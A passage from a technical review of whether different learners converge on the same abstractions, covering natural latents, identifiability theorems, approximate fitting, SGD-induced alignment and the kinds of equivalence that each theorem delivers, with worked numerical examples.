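A learner ten steps away can use both bits, but a learner 300 steps away can use only the second. As distance goes to infinity, no information remains, so the Telephone theorem gives every learner the same empty summary. Like these bits, the gear's speed counts as an abstraction only up to a certain distance.

Chan, Lang and Jenner ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or whether one can move smoothly between them. The table has separate levels because one bit's error rate is a hundred times the other's. Over a wide range of distances, the first bit has disappeared and the second is almost intact, so learners anywhere in that range would keep the same variable. If a system had thousands of bits with error rates spread evenly between these two, each distance would have its own set of surviving variables.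 Learners at different distances would then have slightly different concepts, with no natural boundary between levels.

Wentworth accepted the objection and said that finite approximations were already a major focus of his work. The original complaint does not apply to the theorem in *Natural Latents*, which covers two observables at any distance. But the question about separate levels is still open. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a system in which one part stays fixed while the rest becomes random requires a gap between slow and fast changes like the one in the table. How often real systems have such a gap is an empirical question.

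The critics also pointed out that the Telephone theorem does not limit how large a summary may be. If no step in a chain adds noise, the theorem still holds, but the summary is as detailed as M₁ itself. Wentworth had written that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was "basically proven", and he conceded that he had claimed too much.

### The missing selection theorem

Even if locality fixes the observables and a natural latent exists over them, a learner might not use it. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in 2023 that no selection theorem implied that learners converge on natural abstractions. A selection theorem shows that a system under some pressure, such as natural selection or a training procedure, will develop some property. It was also unclear which learners such a theorem should cover. Wentworth's hypothesis at the time was "distributed systems produced by local selection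 pressures", which plausibly fits both brains and neural networks.

The informal reasons that Wentworth and Lorell give for expecting learners to use natural latents, limited bandwidth and robustness to single inputs, are ideas for such a theorem. The paint tins from the last section show what the bandwidth argument would have to establish. A network sees the colour and fill of the first tin and has to predict the colour and fill of the second, but its middle layer can pass on only one yes-or-no message. Its average loss, measured in bits, depends on the message:

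| Message about the first tin | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Its colour | 1.00 |
| Whether it is both red and overfull | 1.69 |
| Its fill | 2.00 |
| Whether it is red or overfull but not both | 2.00 |

Only colour, or colour with its labels swapped, gives the lowest loss, so training that reaches that loss must produce the natural latent. If the middle layer can pass on two such messages instead of one, training no longer favours colour as a separate variable, because Bob's scrambled pair of bits gives the same loss of 1 bit as colour and fill. Large networks usually have layers with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a selection theorem for them would have to identify another reason why training favours such variables, or show that training makes a wide layer behave like a narrow one.

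The identifiability literature already contains results with roughly the form of a selection theorem. In Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about classifiers, the selection pressure is the training loss, and the property selected for is an embedding that is linear in the factors behind the data. But those factors need not be natural latents. A selection theorem for natural latents could use the same method, but would need to replace the assumptions about the data with ones about redundancy and mediation.

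Even then, a learner that would reach a minimum in theory may not find it in practice. A reviewer of Chan, Lang and Jenner's post argued that the research needs to engage more with learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a learner needs. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, it matters whether they can do so with realistic amounts of both.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also found no result showing that natural abstractions are discrete. The mathematics defined all the redundant information in a system at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. Any patch of a rotating gear reveals the gear's speed and temperature, so the largest redundant latent over two patches contains both. Every mixture of the two is also redundant. A learner that stored two different mixtures would satisfy the theorem as well as one that stored speed and temperature separately.

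Comparing several pairs of observables could separate temperature from speed. Suppose the gear turns in a fixed bearing that has the same temperature. A patch of the gear and a patch of the bearing both reveal the temperature, but the bearing does not reveal the speed. The redundant information in this pair therefore includes temperature but excludes any mixture of temperature and speed. Yao and colleagues separate latents similarly, by adding groups of observations that share only some latents. A learner that compared only patches of the gear would have no such reason to separate temperature from speed.

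## What happens when learners fit the data only approximately

The argument from identifiability to convergence requires both learners to reach exactly the same distribution over the observables. Real learners fall short of this because they have too little data, because training stops before the best fit, or because no model in their class can match the true distribution. Each of these affects agreement between the learners differently.

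### Too little data, unfinished training and the wrong model class

A shortage of data does the most harm when a model class is only barely identifiable. Suppose two learners apply principal component analysis to two independent Gaussian observables with variances 1.1 and 1. Because the variances differ, the solution is unique up to order and sign. But with n samples, a learner's axes are typically off by about 10.5/√n radians, which is 6 degrees for 10,000 samples. With 100 samples, the axes are close to arbitrary. These errors barely affect the learners' predictions. A learner whose axes are off by 45 degrees is only 0.002 nats from the true distribution in KL divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The identifiability theorem applies equally whether the larger variance is 1.1 or 1.0001, so it doesn't specify how much data the learners need.

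More data would eventually make these two learners converge, but it does not help if training stops early, because a learner can have nearly the lowest possible loss and still be far from the solution that attains it.

Two learners can still agree when their model class excludes the true distribution. If one model in the class fits better than all others and both learners find it, they have the same distribution, and the theorem applies as before. But several models may tie for the best fit. Suppose there are red, green and blue pictures, and each carries the label of its own colour 80% of the time and each other label 10% of the time. A network with a dot-product readout and a one-dimensional embedding has to place the three labels along a line, and the middle label can never be the single most probable one. The data are symmetric across the colours, so a model with green in the middle fits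 as well as one with blue there. One learner may embed red, green and blue pictures at about −1, 0 and 1, and another at about −1, 1 and 0. Both have the lowest loss their class allows, yet no linear map converts one embedding into the other, and more data or training would not change this.

### Two networks that arrange the same labels differently

Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks can have distributions that are close in KL divergence but embeddings that are not close, even up to a linear map.

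Their construction is easiest to follow with four labels and two dimensions. Two networks place the labels at these points:

| Label | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Truck | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Ship | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each network embeds every picture at the point for the picture's label. The unembedding of a label is the same point multiplied by a number ρ. For a picture of a cat, "cat" gets a score of ρ, the label on the opposite side gets −ρ, and the other two get 0. Both networks give "cat" a probability of 91% if ρ is 3 and 99.5% if ρ is 6. They disagree only about which wrong label is least likely. The KL divergence between them shrinks as ρ grows, from 0.13 nats for ρ = 3 to 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12.

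The embeddings stay the same throughout, and no linear map relates the two networks' embeddings. A linear map sends opposite points to opposite points, but cats and trucks are opposite in the first network and at right angles in the second. In the first network, the sum of the two coordinates is 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, so a linear probe separates them perfectly. In the second, no straight line separates the two animals from the two vehicles. A concept can therefore be a direction in one network and not in another, even though their predictions are nearly identical.

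The linear identifiability proof fails here because it uses log-odds between outputs, however improbable those outputs are. For a picture of a cat, the log-odds of "dog" against "truck" are ρ in the first network and −ρ in the second. This difference increases as ρ grows, but the KL divergence between the networks falls towards zero because it weights each difference in log-probability by the probability of the output.

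The general construction works for any embedding dimension M with at least M + 2 outputs. It starts from a network whose unembeddings all have length ρ and reassigns them among the outputs. It then moves each input's embedding so that its length and its angle to its label's unembedding are the same as before. For a suitable reassignment, the old and new embeddings are not linearly related, and the KL divergence tends to zero as ρ increases. A separate construction covers the case of exactly M + 1 outputs.

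Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs and measured how similar their embeddings were by mean canonical correlation. This method finds the two directions, one in each embedding, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. A value of 1 means that a linear map converts one embedding into the other.

| Length of unembeddings (ρ) | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
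|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The four-label example is milder. One direction, which separates cats and ships from dogs and trucks, still matches perfectly, so the mean is 0.5.

A corollary is that if each distinct input in a dataset has only one label, two networks can both have a cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. No network of this kind can reach a loss of exactly zero, because that would take infinite scores, so the optimum that identifiability theorems assume does not exist for such a dataset.

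Approximate fitting matters for Reizinger and colleagues' theorem that classifiers recover the factors behind the data. In their model of the data, classes overlap, so the true class probabilities are not all 0 or 1 and the lowest expected loss is attainable. But each image in a training set normally has only one label, and a flexible enough network can push its training loss towards zero without matching the true probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the theorem may need more assumptions to guarantee similar representations in practice.

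The construction makes every prediction nearly certain, which is plausible for a classifier of clear photographs but less so for a language model, since most texts have several plausible next words. When outputs have a substantial probability, a small KL divergence between two models keeps their log-odds fairly close. If the models' predictions for a text differ by 0.0001 nats, no token's probability can differ by more than about 0.007, so a token with a probability of 10% in one model has between 9.3% and 10.7% in the other. However, the linear identifiability proof uses the log-odds of the same M + 1 tokens for every text. If M is 1,000, at least one of those 1,001 tokens has a probability below 0.1% for any given text, and its log-odds could still differ a lot between the models. A small KL divergence therefore does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion for language models either.

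### Trained networks with similar losses

Nielsen and colleagues also looked for this kind of disagreement in trained networks. They trained ResNet18 networks with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Images of each class formed a cluster. Some classes, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but other neighbours changed. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

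The pair shows that networks can perform equally well with different embeddings. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than for any pair in the simulation, so this example does not establish the same for small divergences. Their loss of 1.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 30% for the correct class, so the networks were also far from certain.

The two-dimensional embedding probably makes disagreement more likely. Ten clusters around a circle have only two neighbours each, so different runs can put different classes side by side. With nine dimensions, a network could place all ten classes at equal distances. Exchanging the labels would then amount to a rotation or reflection, which is a linear map, so this kind of disagreement would disappear, though others would remain possible.

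In a second experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify artificial points in a plane by their angle from one axis. They used 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept the networks with more than 90% accuracy. All the networks had two-dimensional embeddings. Wider networks were more similar to one another in both their distributions and their embeddings, and the similarity varied less from pair to pair. Roeder and colleagues had expected this to happen as networks grow, although results on two-dimensional toy data are weak evidence about large models.

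### A distance that limits disagreement

Since KL divergence does not limit how much embeddings differ, Nielsen and colleagues define another distance that does. For each output y, one takes log p(y|x) and divides it by the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log-odds of y against a reference output. One does the same for the other model, subtracts, and computes the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. A similar calculation exchanges the roles of inputs and outputs. The log-likelihood variance distance is the largest of the resulting values. (It has two further terms, which make it a proper metric but which had almost no weight in the experiments.)

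This distance takes improbable outputs into account. In the four-label example, increasing ρ multiplies all log-odds by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it, so the distance does not shrink as the predictions become more certain. In the simulated pairs, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

If the distance between two models is at most ε, their embeddings differ by at most 2Mε on a measure that ranges from 0 to 1. The measure compares the scores that the embeddings give to M outputs, relative to the reference output, so linear maps that leave the predictions unchanged do not affect it. A value of 0 means that the two sets of scores are the same up to a rotation and changes of scale.

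The bound is informative only if 2Mε is below 1. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, M was 2 and the distance was about 1.55, so the theorem limits their dissimilarity to 6.2, although dissimilarity cannot exceed 1 anyway. With a 1,000-dimensional embedding, the distance would have to be below 0.0005. The theorem also requires a stronger form of the diversity condition, which must hold for every choice of M outputs from a set containing all but one of the labels. Nielsen and colleagues think a tighter bound exists, because measured dissimilarity grew more slowly than the bound. But ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which differs from KL divergence to the data only by a constant, so it does not guarantee that the new distance will be small.

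Researchers have studied approximate fit less than exact identifiability. Nielsen and colleagues mention two results. Buchholz and Schölkopf analyzed nonlinear ICA when the function from latents to observables preserves distances, and Träuble and colleagues found that disentanglement methods based on independence are not robust when the true factors are correlated. In the correlated case, the model class is wrong because it assumes independence. This is probably common, since objects in photographs rarely vary independently of their surroundings.

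### Which errors the natural latents theorem allows

Wentworth and Lorell describe their theorem as robust to approximation, and for errors in mediation and redundancy this is correct. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof in terms of entropy. For Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B, the argument comes down to two inequalities:

H(A|B) ≤ I(A; X₁|B) + H(A|X₁)

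I(A; X₁|B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂|B) + H(A|X₂)

Here I(A; X₁|B) is the information that A and X₁ share once B is known. The first inequality holds because learning X₁ after B removes that much of the remaining uncertainty about A, and what is left is at most the uncertainty when only X₁ is known. The second holds because X₂ nearly determines A, so X₁ can provide little more information about A than about X₂. Substituting the second inequality into the first gives the bound from the natural latents section, since I(X₁; X₂|B) is Bob's mediation error.

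Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables, so the guarantee is much weaker when there are many. In their example of 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias, the bias is an approximate natural latent over the rolls, but the bound is poor. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the other 500 as X₂, since each half gives a good estimate of the bias.

The theorem does not allow for differences between Alice's and Bob's predictions about X₁ and X₂. The proof adds Alice's redundancy errors to Bob's mediation error as if both came from one distribution, which is valid only if their distributions over X₁ and X₂ are equal. In replies to readers, a co-author acknowledged that the theorem is not always robust to such differences. One reader had pointed out that a robust version would imply an approximate mapping between a superintelligent AI's latents and people's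 for any part of the world that the AI predicted only slightly better than people do.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that the difference between two learners' latents has no bound proportional to the KL divergence between their distributions. Its example is a communication channel. Suppose X₁ is a random message of 1,000 bits and X₂ is what arrives. Alice is almost sure that the channel works perfectly, but assigns a probability of 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, to the output being random and unrelated to the message. Bob is almost sure that the output is random, and assigns the same probability to a perfect channel. For Alice, the whole message is a natural latent with an error of about 0.001 bits. For Bob, a constant is a natural latent with a similar error. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 20 bits in either direction, yet Alice's latent contains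 1,000 bits and Bob's contains none. With longer messages, the gap between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergence.

Alice and Bob do not agree even roughly in this example. She expects the output to match the message and he expects it not to, so a single transmission would show which of them is right. The post calls the two distributions intuitively very different. The counterexample therefore rules out a particular kind of bound, but it does not show that nearly identical predictions are useless.

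They are enough for small latents. In the example of the two tins of paint, suppose Alice is certain that the colours match, while Bob thinks they differ in one pair out of a hundred. Alice and Bob agree about everything else, so the KL divergence from her distribution to his is about 0.01 nats. We can apply the theorem entirely within Bob's distribution, which is the earlier one with occasional mismatches. Any latent he could use to mediate between the tins therefore determines the first tin's colour to within 0.08 bits.

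More generally, suppose Alice's latent is exactly redundant for her and the KL divergence from her distribution to Bob's is κ nats. Her two ways of computing the latent, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), then differ with a probability of at most κ in Bob's distribution. If the latent has K possible values and κ is at most a half, Bob's mediator determines f₁(X₁) to within

h(κ) + κ·log₂(K − 1) bits

where h(κ) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability κ. For colour, with κ = 0.01, this is 0.08 bits. For a latent with 1,000 bits, it is about 10 bits, or 1% of the latent. The absolute error grows with the amount of detail in the latent, which is how the channel example defeats any bound that depends on the KL divergence alone.

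### Shared data in place of shared predictions

The author who acknowledged the gap also proposed avoiding it by having the learners compress data instead of assigning probabilities, and *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops this proposal. A Solomonoff inductor is an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and favours short ones. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

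The observables are now particular strings x₁, …, xₙ. A learner describes them with one shared string Λ and a separate string φᵢ for each observable, such that a fixed computer outputs xᵢ when given Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the φᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest description of this form for the whole dataset.
- Redundancy: for each xᵢ taken alone, Λ and φᵢ are within ε bits of its shortest description.

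Suppose x₁ and x₂ each consist of the same 10,000 random bits followed by 10,000 random bits of their own. If Λ is the common part, the whole dataset takes about 30,000 bits to describe and each string alone takes 20,000, both the minimum possible. If Λ also includes the private part of x₁, the whole dataset still takes 30,000 bits, but x₂ alone now takes 30,000, so redundancy fails. If Λ is empty, each string alone still takes 20,000 bits, but the dataset takes 40,000, so mediation fails.

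The theorem is that if one learner's Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and another learner's Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

The left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, and x is the whole dataset. If both strings satisfy both conditions, a short program converts each into the other. The title refers to a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for another. If the customer and the bartender both summarise the visible drinks in this way, they will mean nearly the same thing by "one of those".

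Here the learners have no distribution to disagree about, but they must have exactly the same strings, divided in the same way, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". They therefore have to agree on data instead of predictions, which may be easier for two people in a bar than for a person and a network that have learned from different experience. The learners must also use the same computer, or add to the errors the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other.

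The terms ε and ε′ account for imperfect learning. In the example, the common part has only 10,000 bits, so a learner whose description is 10,000 bits longer than necessary gets no useful guarantee about it. No algorithm can compute the shortest description in general, and real learners may be far from it. The O-notation also hides constants that the post does not calculate. One reviewer found the result interesting but noted that the post neither gives a rigorous example of such a latent nor proves that one exists. The reviewer suggested that one could likely be constructed by running one complex program on many long random strings and using the program as Λ.

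### Agreement that comes from training

Training could make learners agree even where no identifiability theorem applies. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) explains a proof that it does in one case, at least for an approximate model of training. The paper studies deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of trainable weights. Fixed matrices before and after these layers stand in for the rest of a larger network. The target is a linear function of the input plus random noise.

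Such a network has infinitely many best solutions, since one layer can multiply its output by any invertible matrix and the next can undo it. Ziyin and Chuang call two representations aligned if they are the same up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. Almost no two best solutions are aligned, so a low loss does not explain alignment.

Their explanation is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which repeatedly changes the weights in small steps after looking at a random batch of data. Earlier work had shown that SGD behaves approximately as if it minimised

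loss + η × (average squared length of the gradient)

where η is the step size and the gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss for one example changes with the weights. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD should therefore prefer those with small gradients.

A small example shows why this leads to alignment. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two networks learn to output (x₁, x₂) from noisy targets, with independent noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The first network sees (x₁, x₂) and the second sees (x₁, 4x₂). Suppose the hidden layer has two units that carry a₁x₁ and a₂x₂, and the output layer divides by a₁ and a₂. Any nonzero a₁ and a₂ give the lowest loss. The average squared length of the gradient is proportional to

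2(a₁² + a₂²) + S(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²)

where S is the sum of the variances of the network's inputs, 2 for the first network and 17 for the second. The expression treats a₁ and a₂ alike, so both have the same size at the minimum: 1 in the first network and about 1.71 in the second. Apart from possible sign changes, the hidden representations are then (x₁, x₂) and 1.71·(x₁, x₂), which are aligned although the networks received differently scaled inputs.

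Ziyin and Chuang prove that every layer of one network aligns with every layer of another, even if the networks differ in depth and width and their data undergo different invertible linear transformations. For linear networks, the gradient term is thus the kind of independently specified bias that was missing from the reply that appeals to shared simplicity biases. It also differs from the causes Huh and colleagues suggested for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, such as a preference for simple functions, because all the competing solutions compute the same function.

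The result is fragile, however, and Ziyin and Chuang list six ways to break it. One is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. In the example, a small penalty of this kind without the gradient term would give hidden representations of (x₁, x₂) in the first network and (x₁, 2x₂) in the second, which are not aligned. Training in infinitely small steps also breaks alignment, because the gradient term then vanishes and the solution depends on the initial weights. The other four are:

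- transforming the labels differently for the two networks
- giving each network some relevant features that the other lacks
- stopping at a point that is not a global minimum
- reaching a region where the loss curves so sharply that SGD cannot settle into the aligned solution.

The proof also requires the prediction errors at the optimum to be independent of the input, which would fail if the model class could not represent the target. So the result does not cover learners that fit the data only approximately, since it too assumes the best possible fit and explains only how training chooses among the solutions that achieve it. It also concerns the minimisers of an approximate description of SGD, and Ziyin and Chuang leave open whether SGD itself converges to them. They regard extending the result to nonlinear networks as a crucial next step.

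Even if the mechanism extends to large networks, it would support a narrower claim than the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it predicts agreement only among networks trained by SGD under suitable conditions. Whether people share those networks' representations would depend on whether brains learn under a similar pressure. In the solved model, the first layer mainly converts the input to a standard form and the intermediate layers do little meaningful computation, so the networks agree without having learned anything like a set of concepts.

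## The same up to what: how much agreement each theorem delivers

The argument for convergence requires an equivalence class narrow enough for the two learners' latents to count as the same concepts. Some theorems determine the latents except for their order and units, while others determine only the information the latents carry.

### Six kinds of agreement

Two results about learners that see pairs of observations, from before and after some change, help to fill out the range.

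*On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) describes a 2022 result by Brehmer and colleagues in which an intervention changes the latents, but the learner does not know which latent was targeted. If every latent has some chance of being the only one targeted, and the learner knows how many latents there are, it can recover the causal graph (which latents influence which) and each latent up to an invertible function of that latent alone.

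*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves the other result, for pairs made up of an image and an altered copy, such as a cropped or recoloured one. It calls the latents that the alterations never affect "content" and the rest "style". Under smoothness and some other conditions, a learner recovers the content as a block, in the same sense as in Yao and colleagues' theorem. The latents may depend on one another, which many earlier theorems did not allow. But people decide what counts as content when they choose the alterations. For example, colour is style if the copies are recoloured, but content if they are only mirrored.

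The table lists six equivalences. In its examples, one learner tracks the speed v and temperature T of a rotating gear, and the table shows what another learner might track instead.

| Equivalence | Example | Theorem | What the learners share | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | (3T, −2v) | Classical theorem of independent component analysis (ICA) | The individual factors | Order, sign and units |
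| Rotation or reflection | ((v + T)/√2, (v − T)/√2) | Nelson and colleagues, with some error | All distances between inputs | The axes |
| Invertible linear map | (v + T, v + 2T) | Roeder and colleagues | Everything a linear probe can read | Axes, distances and angles |
| Separate invertible function of each factor | (v³, eᵀ) | Brehmer and colleagues | The individual factors and their causal graph | Order, and the shape of each factor's scale |
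| Recovery of a block | v and T after the swirl, still separate from the lighting | von Kügelgen and colleagues | The information in the block, separated from the rest | Which variables inside the block encode it |
| Any one-to-one relabelling | A scrambled code for v and T | Wentworth and Lorell, if both latents are natural | The information | The whole encoding |

The rows go only roughly from narrow to wide, because some equivalences overlap without one containing the other. For example, rescaling keeps the factors separate but changes distances, while rotation preserves distances but mixes the factors. Which of these counts as closer agreement depends on how the latents will be used.

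### A gear described by two mixtures

To explain Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine a system that tracks only a single mixture of the gear's speed and temperature. Such a system has lost information, so no invertible map relates it to one that tracks both. A harder case for the claim is a learner that tracks two mixtures and loses nothing:

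m₁ = v + T and m₂ = v + 2T

Here v and T are deviations from the average, in suitable units. We can recover them as v = 2m₁ − m₂ and T = m₂ − m₁.

Suppose two networks with dot-product readouts predict whether a gear will run normally, squeak or smoke. The plain network embeds a gear as (v, T), and the mixed network embeds it as (m₁, m₂). Both give "normal" the unembedding (0, 0).

| | Plain network | Mixed network |
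|---|---|---|
| Unembedding of "squeak" | (1, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Unembedding of "smoke" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Embedding of a gear with v = 2 and T = 1 | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Score of "squeak" for this gear | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Score of "smoke" for this gear | 1 | −3 + 4 = 1 |

The scores also match for every other gear, so the networks always make the same predictions. The diversity condition holds, so the two networks are equivalent under the theorem of Roeder and colleagues. But under the discreteness claim, speed and temperature are natural abstractions and arbitrary mixtures of them are not.

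Every invertible 2 × 2 matrix gives another pair of mixtures with the same predictions, so the equivalence class is a continuous family. According to the discreteness claim, real learners do not spread out over such a family. The linear guarantee cannot support this claim, because it would hold whether every learner used v and T or each had its own mixtures. It is not evidence against the claim either, since the theorem allows mixtures without implying that any learner uses them.

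The choice of mixtures can matter in practice, for example when each learner hears a new word for one gear and extends it to the nearest other gear in its own representation.

| Gear | (v, T) | Distance from the named gear | (m₁, m₂) | Distance from the named gear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named gear | (0, 0) | – | (0, 0) | – |
| Fast and cool | (2, −1) | 2.24 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Average speed, warm | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | 2.24 |

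The plain learner applies the word to the warm gear, and the mixed learner applies it to the fast, cool one. Wentworth and Lorell see a sign of convergence in how easily babies learn words from a few examples, but linear equivalence does not ensure that two learners generalise alike from one example. Equivalence up to rotation would ensure this, at least for learners that generalise by distance.

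The outputs arguably single out speed and temperature here. The log-odds of "squeak" against "normal" equal v in both networks, so anyone can find the direction for speed from the readout. A language model's vocabulary may single out many concepts in the same way. But people supplied those concepts when they coined the words, and the theorem shows only that both networks represent what the words distinguish.

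A theorem with a narrower equivalence class would better support discreteness, but the factors it identifies might not be the concepts we expect. For example, friction heats a turning gear, so suppose its temperature is T = 0.5v + u, where v is its speed, u is the effect of the surroundings, and v and u are independent and non-Gaussian. A learner that applies ICA to v and T recovers a single definite pair of factors, v and u, up to order and scale. But u equals T − 0.5v, a mixture of temperature and speed.

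### The same information in an unreadable form

Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the results on natural abstractions, at the wide end of the table, concern information and ignore how a learner encodes it. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation, which reshuffles a set of values and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse.

A standard candidate for a one-way function raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by a prime. With base 2 and the prime 11, the exponents 1 to 10 give the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, and anyone can recover an exponent by looking up its remainder in this list. With a suitable prime of 600 digits, a computer can still calculate the remainder in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the exponent in a practical time. The exponent and the remainder still carry the same information,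 since each determines the other.

Suppose two observables, X₁ and X₂, contain the same long random string s, and each also has some private noise. Alice's latent is s, and Bob's is π(s), where π is a one-way permutation. Both latents mediate between X₁ and X₂ and can be computed from either observable, so both are natural. The natural latents theorem then implies that they are isomorphic, but someone who has only Bob's latent cannot, in practice, work out Alice's.

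Whether Bob has a use for π(s) depends on what he does with his latent. If he has to generate a plausible X₂ from it, he must be able to recover s. Translation is then easy as well, because Bob can generate an X₂ and Alice can compute her latent from it with the function she already uses on real observations. With exact natural latents this always gives the right answer. But if Bob only has to judge whether a given X₂ fits, he can apply π to the string in X₂ and compare the result with his latent, much as a website checks a password against a scrambled copy. He can do this perfectly without being able to recover s. So the objection based on π(s) has less force for learners that can generate what they predict than for learners that only evaluate it.

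Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that when people say different systems learn the same abstractions, they mean that the abstractions are recognisably the same and fairly easy to translate. The common view that convergence would make AI alignment much easier also depends on this. They contrast Wentworth's results with interpretability researcher Chris Olah's version of the universality hypothesis, which concerns the circuits that networks use to compute features as well as the information in those features. They also mention existing work on a form of information theory that accounts for limits on computation. Results about natural abstractions might carry over to it, but they expect this could require a lot of work and important changes.

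Wentworth agreed completely, replying in 2023 that encoding had been his main topic for the past month and would probably remain so. The theorem he and Lorell published in 2025 still measures agreement by conditional entropy, which is zero for s and π(s) in both directions. The version for Solomonoff inductors has the same problem, because it measures the length of the program that converts one latent into the other, not its running time. A very short program can reverse π by trying every possible string, but it would never finish in practice.

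### Networks of different sizes

The linear identifiability theorem requires both networks to have embeddings of the same dimension. Marconato and colleagues remove this restriction by comparing only the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions.

Any component of an embedding that is orthogonal to all the unembedding differences has no effect on the probabilities. After these components are removed, the embeddings span a subspace whose dimension is the model's effective complexity. Two models are extended-linearly equivalent if they have the same effective complexity and if invertible linear maps, which together preserve the scores, relate the remaining parts of their embeddings and of their unembedding differences. The theorem is that two models have the same next-token distribution if and only if they are extended-linearly equivalent.

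For example, we could give the mixed network a third coordinate n for the number of teeth on the gear, so that its embedding is (v + T, v + 2T, n), and set the third coordinate of every unembedding to 0. It still makes the same predictions as the plain network, and both networks have an effective complexity of 2. A linear probe can find speed and temperature in both, but can find the number of teeth only in the larger one. The third coordinate could instead be any other function of the input, however irregular.

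If n varied far more than the other coordinates, it would dominate a plot of the network's main principal components. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers see parallel word pairs in such plots of real language models, so the unconstrained components must be small in those models. Equal predictions cannot explain why they are small. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the chosen dimension may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours certain members of the equivalence class. The second suggestion is another appeal to shared biases.

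The theorem also implies that networks of very different ability are not equivalent. A network's effective complexity depends only on the distribution it predicts, and cannot exceed its embedding dimension. If a network with 4,000 dimensions makes predictions that need all of them, no network with 1,000 dimensions can match it exactly. The theorem therefore covers a small model paired with a larger one that leaves part of its embedding unused, but not with one that uses the extra dimensions to predict better. The second case matters more to anyone who hopes to share concepts with a more capable system.

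### Interventions that hit several variables at once

Learners may also agree on groups of variables without agreeing on the individual variables in each group. Brehmer and colleagues' result requires interventions on every latent individually, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in many systems. Li and colleagues ask what a learner can recover when each intervention targets an arbitrary group of latents and cuts them off from their usual causes. As before, the learner sees pairs of observations but does not know which latents were targeted.

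Their worked example has five numbered latents. Suppose these are the humidity and brightness of a room, the power of a motor, and the speed and temperature of a gear. Power affects speed, and speed affects temperature. None of these three affects the room.

| Latents that the intervention hits | Latents that may change | Latents that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Speed, temperature | Power, humidity, brightness |
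| Speed and temperature | Speed, temperature | Power, humidity, brightness |
| Power and temperature | Power, speed, temperature | Humidity, brightness |

The learner can detect which part of its representation stays exactly the same within a pair. Humidity and brightness always stay the same together, and speed and temperature always fall on the same side of the division between what stays the same and what doesn't. Power goes with the room in two cases and with the gear in the third. The theorem therefore guarantees three blocks: humidity with brightness, power alone, and speed with temperature. It also guarantees the causal relations between the blocks, so the learner can learn that power influences the gear, but it guarantees nothing about how speed and temperature influence each other.

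A second theorem separates speed from temperature in this case. Speed is the only latent that the first two interventions both hit, so it is the only one whose new value is unrelated to the prior state after either intervention. If speed is a single real number, the learner can isolate it, though without learning its place in the causal graph. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for temperature, which a learner could still store mixed with speed.

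(Li and colleagues' written definition asks only that a transformation of one model's variable have the same distribution as the other's. Taken literally, this is too weak, because one can transform any continuous variable to have the distribution of any other by matching percentiles. Their proof outline, which tracks the latents that stay fixed within a pair, points to the stronger reading used here.)

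These guarantees depend on which interventions are in the learner's data. A learner trained on only the last kind in the table would be guaranteed to recover two blocks, one for the room and one for everything else. Li and colleagues argue that the coarse model is in some ways the "real" one given the data, because it is the simplest structure common to all models that fit. But new interventions change the coarse model, so this claim is as much about the data as about the system. The theorems also assume a perfect fit, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have a scalable method for finding such models.

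### Whether coarse agreement is enough

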